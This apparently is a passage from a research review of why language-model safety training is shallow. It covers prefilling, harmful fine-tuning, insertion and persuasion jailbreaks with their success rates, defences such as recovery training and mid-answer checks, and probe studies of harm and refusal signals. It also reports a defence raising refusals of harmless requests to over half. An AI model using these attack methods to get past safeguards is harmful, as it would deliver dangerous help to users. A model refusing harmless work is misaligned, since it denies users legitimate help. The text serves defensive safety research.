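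In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of shallowness inside several open models, including Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to find the components most useful for telling true answers from false ones, then switched off the top 10 percent of those in the first 11 layers. The classifiers' accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance, on true and false answers but stayed close to 100 percent on safe and unsafe ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals don't depend on reasoning.

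That may be too strong, because the safety classification was much easier from the start, with near-perfect accuracy in almost every layer, and so could survive damage that ruins a harder task. Their repair results are more persuasive. Attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 26 percent of the time on average after ordinary safety training, and 7.6 percent after safety training on examples with written-out reasons.

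Some papers merge the two meanings. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) defines shallow safety as refusal set off by "superficial lexical patterns at the onset of generation", which combines surface cues with early tokens. The distinction matters because each kind of shallowness needs a different fix. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the safety decision in a few tokens but has the model assess the request in writing first. The resulting model is still shallow in roughly the early-token sense, but it relies less on surface cues. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) addresses only the early-token problem. Partway through an answer, it inserts the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn, and finds that the model's internal activity at those markers clearly separates harmful answers from safe ones, however long the answer already is.

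### Harmful advice late in a long chat

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot about losing weight. Early on they ask how little a person can eat, and the model declines and suggests a doctor. Forty messages later they ask again in a slightly different way, and the model gives them a dangerous diet plan.

If poor transfer is the cause, the model learned to refuse mostly in short conversations, and a chat this long is unfamiliar to it. Forty messages about gardening should then weaken the refusal nearly as much as forty about dieting, and safety training on long conversations should restore it. Under the conflict explanation, the refusal weakens because of what the messages say. The user has described how much the plan means to them and has rejected every gentler suggestion, so a refusal now looks unhelpful. In that case, messages about gardening should weaken the refusal only a little, while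 the same pleading in a short chat should weaken it a lot.

Shallow training doesn't by itself explain the delay, because every reply has its own first few tokens. The earlier messages must also have made an agreeable opening more likely. A developer could test this by making the fortieth reply begin with a refusal and seeing whether the rest is safe. A reviewer could test the specification explanation by checking whether the rules cover a user whose messages are each acceptable but together show an eating disorder. If the rules clearly require the model to consider the whole conversation, they aren't the cause.

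Wolf and colleagues extend their proof to conversations in which each message has a limited length. For example, if the badly behaved part of the model starts with a weight of one in a thousand and each user message triples its odds, the odds are about two to one in its favor after seven messages. Safety training that made the starting weight a thousand times smaller would delay this by only six or seven messages. Nobody knows the real numbers for a commercial chatbot, and they could be far more favorable, but in this account safety training delays the failure without preventing it.

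The cause may also lie mostly outside the model. The product could have switched the user to a smaller model when they reached a usage limit, or dropped the early messages to save space, including the one in which the user mentioned fainting. A monitor that checks one message at a time might have found nothing to flag. Running the full conversation on the original model, outside the product, would show whether that model still gives the diet plan.

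## Measurements of how far safety training reaches into a response

If the shallow-training explanation is right, a safety-trained model and its base model should differ a lot over the first few tokens of an answer and very little after that. Qi and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing the base and safety-trained chat versions of two small models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B.

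### The opening words of a refusal

The researchers sent the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

The researchers then tried phrases like these on the base models, which had had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize" and let it continue, the rate fell to 14.4 percent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1 percent. The longer phrase cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Base models are trained on plenty of text in which someone starts by declining, and people who start that way usually go on declining.

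So a developer could make a base model look almost as safe as a chat model by teaching it only how to begin its answers. That doesn't prove that Meta's or Google's training worked this way. Llama-2-7B-Chat might also have learned to avoid harmful text later in an answer, and its ordinary refusals would look the same either way. To find out, researchers have to give the chat model a partial harmful answer and see what it predicts next.

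### Per-token KL divergence

Per-token KL divergence compares two models' predictions at a single position in an answer. At the k-th token it is

KLₖ = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. p(v) is the chat model's probability that v comes next, and q(v) is the base model's, given the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

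Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to help. If training raises the probability of the refusal token from 0.05 to 0.95 at the start of the answer, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65 nats. If training raises it from 0.50 to 0.52 at a later position, the divergence is 0.52 × ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.50), or about 0.0008 nats. Three hundred later tokens with the same small change would together add less than a tenth of the opening token's divergence.

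Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They fed these answers to the chat and base models and compared the models' predictions token by token. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on.

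A divergence of 0.5 is still well above zero, however. If the figure is in nats, raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.95 in the two-token example would produce about the same divergence. Training had clearly changed the later predictions too, but KL divergence measures only the size of a change, so it can't show whether the model learned a new punctuation habit or a new reluctance to explain a weapon. The decline along the answer may also have little to do with safety. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work, outside the safety setting, in which the differences between chat models and base models shrank as the text got longer. The measurements fit the shallow-training explanation, but tests of behavior are better evidence for it.

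### What happens when the opening changes

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. In the extreme case Qi and colleagues describe, training reduces the first probability to zero and leaves the second at one. The model then never gives the harmful answer by itself, but always completes it if someone else supplies the first token.

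Prefilling means writing the start of a model's answer for it. Without prefilling, the chat models almost never gave harmful answers. With the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases. With 40 tokens the rate was 57.0 percent, so the first five accounted for most of the increase. That was still below the base model's rate of 68.6 percent without prefilling, which suggests that safety training still had some effect.

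Fine-tuning, or further training, can also change how a response begins. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, in batches of 64. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates to the network, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six, when it had seen each example about four times. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where the original safety training had also had the most effect.

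Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the model less safe. After ten updates on a dataset of chat summaries, the model gave harmful answers 22.1 percent of the time, and this rose only to 25.5 percent after the full run of more than 600 updates. Qi and colleagues suggest that the chat model had come to assign very high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when answering ordinary requests. The summaries began without such a phrase, so the first updates made large corrections to how the model opened its answers, and these may have disrupted the openings of its refusals too.

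To test this, they fine-tuned the model with a penalty for changing its predictions, and made the penalty much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. Training on the 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to only 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty. A weak penalty on every token barely helped (86.2 percent). A strong penalty on every token gave the lowest rate, 0.5 percent, but it made fine-tuning on harmless data less useful. It reduced performance only slightly on writing database queries, but after fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model solved only 2.1 percent of the problems with this penalty, compared with 37.4 percent with the early-token penalty.

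The evidence for protecting the early tokens is weaker when the training data is harmless. The penalty runs also used a warm-up, in which the first ten updates started small and grew. On the chat summaries, the warm-up alone cut the rate of harmful answers from 23.4 to 3.8 percent, and the penalty alone left it at 23.1 percent. On the harmful examples, the warm-up alone had no effect, but the penalty alone brought the rate down to 29.1 percent. Protecting the early tokens therefore seems to matter against someone trying to remove the safety training, while a developer who trains on harmless data can avoid much of the damage by starting with small updates.

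### Training a model to turn back

To address this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal mid-sentence, which they call safety recovery examples. They made 256 sets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came immediately in half of the training examples and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its usefulness.

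The repaired model diverged much more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. Its ordinary answers got slightly worse. In a standard automated comparison, they beat an older OpenAI model's answers 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. The table gives the percentage of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were harmful under several kinds of attack and further training.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
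|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automated search for text to add to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Many sampling settings tried, worst answer kept | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning on chat summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning that plants a hidden trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 |

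The repair nearly stopped prefilling attacks from working and greatly reduced failures from unlucky sampling. It only halved the success rate of the automated search for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. It gave little protection against people who retrain the model on harmful material, so it would not secure a model that anyone can download.

Meta hadn't released its training data, so the researchers had to add their recovery examples to a finished chat model instead of including them in its safety training from the start. That leaves open whether the recovery examples helped or whether any extra safety training would have. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* compares the two using copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on the same set of requests. One copy was trained on plain refusals and the other on refusals that follow a harmful opening. With 25 tokens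 prefilled, the first gave harmful answers 75.3 percent of the time and the second 3.8 percent. The improvement evidently comes from training the model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer, not from more safety training of the usual kind. Determining whether a successful repair also identifies the cause would require testing rival repairs against each other.

The protection weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a Gemma 2 model trained with Qi and colleagues' method. When a response already contained 500 harmful tokens, the model refused to continue in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary version of the model almost never refused, so the training had some effect well past the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues used.

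### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues blamed the training data, which almost never includes a harmful opening followed by a refusal. Two later papers argue that the way the network learns also contributes to the problem.

Training adjusts a network using a gradient, the direction and size of the change that would most improve the result. When a model learns to imitate an example answer, the gradient raises the score of each token in the example in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives it. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a refusal and gives a later word a probability of 0.98, the increases are proportional to 0.95 for "I" and 0.02 for the later word.

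*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* builds a proof on this. It uses the term autoregressive consistency for a model's tendency to continue whatever text it has begun. The formal version assumes that, after some position in the answer, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The argument then has four steps:

1. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well. The later tokens of the example answer therefore contribute little to the gradient, and most of the update comes from the tokens that start the refusal.

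2. Where a model is nearly certain of the next token, a small change in the scores barely changes the probabilities. The proof shows that the gradient of these probabilities is at most C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the scores depend on the network's weights. With ε at 0.01, that is 0.14 × C. The assumption covers harmful answers as well as refusals, so a harmful answer that is already under way is also hard to shift.

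3. After one update, the late predictions are therefore almost what they were before. The model is still nearly certain about them, and the next update concentrates on the early tokens again.

4. The same reasoning applies to each following update. If the updates are small enough for the number of steps, the late predictions stay close to those of the base model throughout the training.

The proof's weak point is its assumption of near certainty. In measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5. At that value √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound no longer restricts anything, and the push on a later token would be 0.5, about half of the 0.95 in the example above. The paper argues that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where the rest of the probability goes to other ways of saying the same thing. That is plausible,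 and it would mean that much of the later training only changes the wording of a refusal. But the proof then describes an idealized case, and real training is probably less concentrated on the first few tokens. The proof also covers only imitation of examples and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It does not cover reinforcement learning with a reward model.

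Bach and colleagues give different reasons. The model uses each early token to predict every later one, so the parts of the network that handle early tokens receive corrections from many places in the answer. A late token contributes only to its own prediction, and they argue that passing through a longer context dilutes its signal.

They looked for traces of this unfinished learning in what they call base-favored tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. Harmful contexts had more of these tokens than harmless ones, about 45 compared with 30 at the start of an answer and 35 compared with 25 later. These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to one, so training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and the less likely tokens are base-favored by definition. Most of the base-favored tokens were also punctuation,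 formatting and common words.

Bach and colleagues' intervention is more informative. While Llama 3.1 8B wrote an answer, their software lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more strongly, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of a short prefilling attack fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, with little change in most tests of general ability. Because running two models at once takes extra computation, they also trained the effect into a single model, and report that attacks on Llama and Qwen models succeeded 48 to 98 percent less often. This is good evidence that moving the later tokens away from the base model prevents harm, but weaker evidence about why the original training left those tokens close to it.

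Both accounts hold that safety training changes later tokens too little, but the consistency account also predicts that harmful text can redirect a model partway through an answer. If a model tends to continue whatever it has begun, a harmful passage should be able to redirect it at any point, even after a long and proper refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random place in a refusal and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then produced harmful content more than 75 percent of the time.

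Qi and colleagues' recovery training also helped against insertions, but less than it did against prefilling. With a passage of 25 tokens, 18.4 percent of insertions still worked, compared with 3.8 percent of prefills. Training the model on insertions, each placed where it was most inclined to continue harmfully, then reduced successful insertions to 2.7 percent. It also protected Llama-2-7B-Chat against the automated search for added text, whose success rate fell from 34.5 to 2.5 percent. However, training a model at some points can still leave it weak at others. On Gemma-2-9b-it, 25-token prefills succeeded 13.8 percent of the time after the new training, compared with 7.1 percent after Qi and colleagues'.

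### Checking during the answer, and deciding before it

*Any-Depth Alignment* inserts assistant-turn markers partway through an answer, without retraining the model. These markers normally come just before the point where the model learned to refuse. About every 100 tokens, the software in the simpler version copies the answer so far, adds the markers to the copy and has the model continue it for up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues.

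The second version uses a simple classifier to detect harmful answers from the network's internal activity at the inserted markers, without waiting for the model to write anything more. On open models from several companies, it stopped nearly all harmful answers, even after 2,500 harmful tokens. It also worked on a DeepSeek model for which the first version was less reliable, because that model often failed to refuse even when its internal activity showed that the text was harmful. A low KL divergence late in an answer therefore doesn't mean that the network's internal activity has stopped showing whether the text is harmful. Whoever runs the model has to apply the check, so someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out.

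*ShallowDefend*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, has the model start every turn of a conversation by writing an assessment of what the user really wants. The model then writes a one-word decision, such as "comply" or "refuse", before it replies. The researchers trained this with reinforcement learning on an equal mix of harmless conversations and ones in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. In one version, the reward is based on whether the decision in the last turn matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful or harmless, so no second model has to judge the reply.

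In that version, the share of safe replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent, averaged over five sets of these attacks. Asking the model to use the same format without the training raised the share only to 66.3 percent, so most of the gain came from the training. Removing the decision but keeping the assessment did more harm than any other change the researchers tried. Without the decision line, the model did worse against attacks written by people than the undefended model did.

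The per-token divergence between the model before and after this training is also distributed differently. It is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades once the reply begins. The training still mainly affects the early part of the output, but that part now contains an explicit judgment about the request.

The method is weaker than its average suggests. Only 58.5 percent of replies to human-written attacks were safe, and the tests replayed fixed scripts, so no attacker could adapt to the new defense. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, yet the refusal rate on one of its two over-refusal tests rose from 30.0 to 54.4 percent, and from 15.6 to 56.8 percent for Qwen3-8B, the other model trained. The test picks harmless requests that look suspicious, but a model that refuses more than half of them has still replaced one of the failures seen in deployed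 products with another.

### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all of these results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Measuring per-token KL divergence requires the full predictions of both a chat model and its base model, and outsiders have neither for the leading commercial systems. Outsiders can only test whether such a model recovers from a harmful opening, and only if the company lets customers write the start of an answer.

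*Any-Depth Alignment* did this with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that the researchers considered strongly protected. After 100 harmful tokens, it refused to continue in fewer than 25 percent of cases. The refusal rate for OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss fell below 10 percent after only 25 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed refusals that came later or were worded differently. Even so, the large drop shows that the weakness wasn't limited to small models or to the training methods of 2023. With the markers inserted again, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

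The effects of safety training may also be less concentrated on early tokens in current models than in Llama-2-7B-Chat. That model opens 96 percent of its refusals with a stock phrase, which makes the shortcut easy to learn. OpenAI's newer training rewards partial answers and safe alternatives, which can't all begin the same way, and a reasoning model may settle on refusing before it starts its answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, reports that its safety training produced high divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and answer on safety-related requests, and low divergence on general requests. High divergence doesn't guarantee safe text, but the result shows that training a language model doesn't have to concentrate the changes on early tokens.

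*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) draws a much broader conclusion, calling safety training after pretraining "fundamentally shallow" and arguing for moving it into pretraining. Besides the early-token results, it cites findings that a handful of examples can undo the training, that refusal depends on a small fraction of the network's neurons, and that a single direction in the network's internal activity can control refusal. These are different properties, since a model could decide whether to refuse using a few neurons and still apply that decision to every token of an answer. Training could also change the model's predictions throughout an answer, and a little fine-tuning could still undo those changes. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more cautiously finds the evidence compatible with shallow training in selected models and settings. It warns that locating refusal in one part of a network doesn't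 show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

The people who got harmful help from commercial chatbots in the GAO tests used ordinary products, which don't let customers write the first words of the reply. Their messages had to get the chatbot to begin its answer cooperatively, and shallow training alone doesn't explain why it did. OpenAI and Anthropic have both the base and finished versions of their current models, so they could measure how much safety training changed the models' predictions after the opening words. Publishing the divergence at each position in harmful and harmless answers would show whether the 2024 pattern still holds.

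## Studies of what models recognise when they fail

When a chatbot gives harmful help, either the model didn't recognise internally that the request was harmful, or it did and helped anyway. If it didn't, safety training probably didn't carry over to that kind of request, which points to poor transfer. If it did, another goal may have outweighed the refusal (the conflict explanation), or training may have changed little beyond the opening words of its replies (the shallow-training explanation).

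Even when a model recognises that a request is harmful, its failure to refuse may still be due to safety training that transferred poorly. The model may have learned from pretraining to detect harm in an unfamiliar request without having learned to refuse it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) raises this possibility about its own results. A missing harm signal is therefore good evidence for poor transfer, but the presence of one is evidence against only the simplest version of that explanation.

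### Probes and steering

As a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict something about the text or about what the model will do. A common kind computes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. To build a probe for refusal, a researcher collects activations from requests that a model refused and requests that it answered, fits w and b to tell the two groups apart, and checks the probe on new requests.

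A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one group from the average of the other. The difference is a direction, and steering means adding it to the activations while the model runs. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The harm direction would be (2, 0). Adding it to a harmless question's activation of (1.2, 0.5) gives (3.2, 0.5), close to the harmful average. If the model now refuses the question, the direction affects refusals.

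A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe could probably tell French requests from English ones even if language had no effect on the model's refusals. What a probe detects also depends on its training examples. If the model refused every harmful example and answered every harmless one, the probe can't separate harm from refusal, or either from a topic, such as weapons, that appears only in the harmful examples. Steering is better evidence of cause, but adding one direction to the activations can disturb several behaviors at once.

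Outsiders can't read the activations of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, so the probe results below come from downloadable models, most of them with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's message with activations at the last of the markers that open the assistant's turn. Activations at both positions can carry information about the whole request, but refusal depends partly on the markers. Without them, Llama-3-8B refused 58.9 percent of harmful requests, down from 96.0 percent, and the other two models' refusal rates fell by about 15 and 17 points.

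At each position, the researchers separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the user's message, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. After the markers, both results reversed. The first position therefore seems to carry information about whether the request is harmful, and the second about whether the model will refuse it.

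The researchers used steering to test for causation. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama-3-8B refuse most of them, up to 94 percent with the harm direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction. To find out whether the two directions did different things, the researchers then asked the model whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. The answer should change from "No" to "Certainly" if steering makes the model judge a harmless request to be harmful, but stay at "No" if steering only makes the model more likely to refuse. The harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", and the refusal direction generally didn't.

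That is good evidence for separate harm and refusal signals, although the harm direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction in Llama-2 and Qwen2. Detecting harm may not be enough to make those models refuse. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that the findings may not hold for larger models.

They also turned the harm signal into a detector, which classes a request as harmful if its activations are closer to the harmful average. The table covers the harmful requests that the model answered and gives the percentage that the detector still classed as harmful.

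| Why the model's answer counts as a failure | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated search added text to the request | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| The attacker placed the request in a jailbreak template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| The attacker reworded the request persuasively | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| The model answered a plain harmful request | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |

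The detector correctly classified between 78.5 and 100 percent of the harmless questions that the models had refused, so it wasn't just labelling everything harmful. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused a question about how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. In such cases, the model seems to react to a sensitive word even though its own harm signal indicates that the question is harmless.

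Both kinds of failure appear in the table. When an automated search finds text that defeats a refusal, the harm signal is nearly always still present, so the strange text didn't work by hiding the harm from these models. Persuasion often removes the signal as well as the refusal. In the two newer models, the detector also missed more than 40 percent of the harmful plain requests that they answered. Poor transfer could explain those misses, but the developers may also not have wanted the models to refuse everything in the test set, which covers 44 categories of harm.

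Fine-tuning gave a clearer result. The researchers trained the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with cooperative answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm signal hardly changed. This fits the finding that a few harmful examples can quickly undo a model's refusals. Fine-tuning seems to change how the models respond to harmful requests without removing their ability to detect harm.

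### The earlier finding that jailbreaks hide the harm

Ball and colleagues had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful requests. To find a harm direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, then compared the activations for the two versions. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the request much less similar to the harm direction. The similarity fell most in Vicuna 13B and only slightly in MPT 7B.

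The two studies may disagree because they measured at different points in the prompt. Ball and colleagues took their main measurements at the tag that ends the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues argue the signal is mostly about refusal. If so, the 2024 result shows mainly that successful jailbreaks reduce refusal, which is nearly true by definition. The harm direction also failed to separate harm from refusal, because models usually refuse a harmful request and answer its harmless rewrite.

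This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Ball and colleagues still found a reduction when they averaged over every token of the request, though it was weaker in three of the four models. The newer study also found that persuasion can lower the harm signal. Together, the results suggest that some jailbreaks hide a request's harm from the model, while many others leave it visible.

Even in the 2024 data, a reduced harm signal did not fully explain why attacks succeeded. One role-playing attack worked on Qwen 14B 96.9 percent of the time while reducing the signal relatively little. Attacks that placed the request among creative writing tasks reduced it most but succeeded less often. Ball and colleagues call their evidence correlational and allow for a second mechanism, the conflict explanation, in which the model follows the instruction to help even though it has recognised the harm.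 Their first attempt to measure this conflict was inconclusive.

In their steering experiment, they calculated the average change that each type of jailbreak made to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other types. Every attack in this test had previously succeeded. After the subtraction, the average success rate was below 14 percent whichever type the correction came from, compared with 57 to 71 percent when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. The corrections worked across attacks that Wei and colleagues had attributed to conflict and those they had attributed to poor transfer. Different causes may therefore lead to the same internal change, which makes it risky to infer the cause of a failure from the style of the attack.

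### Where reasoning models decide

Written reasoning gives a model more time to act on any harm it detects. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal probe's output throughout this reasoning. They trained the probe on 256 examples, made up of refusals to harmful requests and ordinary replies from everyday conversations.

In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose early in the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the scores were about as high as in safer models of the same family. Models that resisted attacks better, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff.

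The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they switched off 3 percent of the heads, the poorly protected models gave harmful answers less than 10 percent of the time. They also trained two models on the 700 examples with the largest drops. In one test, the models' rates of harmful answers fell from 32.0 and 31.2 percent to 5.0 and 3.0 percent, nearly as low as after training on all 40,000 examples. If so few examples are enough, the models probably didn't have to learn what harm is. But the rival selection methods in the paper's main comparison used at least 5,600 examples each, so it's unclear whether 700 random ones would have worked as well.

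Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, placed the decision to refuse or answer at the start of the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict that decision from the activation at the first reasoning token in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it later answered, the probe identified which was which 84 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. A classifier that saw only the first reasoning word did little better than chance.

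Predicting a decision doesn't prove that the model has already made it. Some requests are more blatant than others, so a person who read only the request could also guess many of the outcomes. The control covered the first word the model wrote, not the text of the request, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

Their experiment with interrupted reasoning provides stronger evidence. The researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at 20 percent of its length and sampled eight final answers from that point. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals, so an even split scores 1 and full agreement scores 0. The average was already below 0.2, roughly the score for a 95-to-5 split. Many passages looked like deliberation, with the text leaning toward refusal and then toward help, or the reverse, but between 71 and 92 percent of those swings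 had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

Reasoning also did not make the models better at judging which requests to refuse. Between 70 and 97 percent of requests had the same majority outcome with reasoning on or off. Where outcomes changed, reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

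The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their probes measure different things. Yin and colleagues trained theirs to tell refused harmful requests from ordinary conversation, so a high score halfway through the reasoning may mean only that the text is about something harmful. Ri and colleagues trained theirs on whether the model finally refused or complied. They also found that refusals and compliances were easy to tell apart at the start of the reasoning, harder in the middle and easier again at the end. That fits a model that discusses the harmful subject in the middle of its reasoning whether or not it will refuse, and gives clearer signs of which it will do when it turns to the answer.

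The two studies also tested different models. Yin and colleagues found the clearest cliffs in small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, while Ri and colleagues tested Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 model, from families in which Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff. Their interpretations still conflict, because Yin and colleagues believe that an intention to refuse lasts through the reasoning and then disappears, whereas Ri and colleagues believe that the reasoning mostly continues a course set at the start. Running the outcome probe at the first reasoning token of a model with a cliff would help settle this. If the probe already predicted compliance at that point, the model never had a stable intention to refuse.

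Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, directly tested how a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. For each of 1,946 requests, many of them borderline, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. Answers that shared the same reasoning agreed much more than answers that shared only the request. So for some requests, the outcome isn't fixed before the reasoning begins.

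They looked more closely at 32 requests for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, where 1 is full compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about written safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually. These requests were unusual because they were chosen for their dependence on the reasoning, so reasoning may still change little for most requests.

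The sensitivity to one opening sentence in the reasoning resembles the way safety behaviour in ordinary chat models depends mostly on the first few tokens of the answer. But Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for its small imitation models. These models' failures, including the refusal cliff, may therefore reflect a lack of safety training rather than its failure. GPT-OSS-20B is a better test of safety training, and the evidence for a sudden early decision in that model is weaker.

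### Refusing with reasoning heads switched off

Researchers can also test what a refusal depends on by disabling part of a model and checking whether it still refuses. Hu and colleagues probed models whose truth-related attention heads they had switched off, and also checked what those models wrote. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 41.4 to 23.8 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options, while its rate of safe responses fell only from 100 to 99.6 percent. Two other Llama models lost about a third of their accuracy, and their rates of safe responses rose very slightly.

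This suggests that a model can refuse obvious requests without the abilities it needs for commonsense questions. The result fits the idea that simple cues trigger refusals, but the test used plain harmful requests, which may not need reasoning. A harder test would use disguised requests that the intact model refuses. The grading is also weak because an automated judge checked whether each response was safe, and a confused or empty response can pass.

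Hu and colleagues also examined failures in a model they had trained to explain its reasons before answering. Only about 15 percent of these failures were mismatches between the reasoning and the answer, including cases where the reasoning was wrong and the answer was safe. So it was fairly uncommon for this model to explain correctly why a request was harmful and then help anyway. Training a model to write down its reasons may make its actions more consistent with what it recognizes, though the reasons can still be wrong.

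### Keeping to a rule after the facts change

A model can also notice the important fact and still follow the wrong rule. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested 12 models on 351 scenarios with four possible actions each, then added an update that changed which action was safe. In their example, a process is running on a file server, and leaving it alone is the cautious choice until an update reveals that it is encrypting the files.

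Models kept their original answer after the update in an average of 32.4 percent of the safety scenarios they had first answered correctly. On everyday commonsense questions with similar updates, the rate was 15.1 percent. All 12 models did worse on the safety scenarios, but the gap ranged from less than 1 point for Qwen3-32B to 56 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Good performance before the update didn't predict good performance after it.

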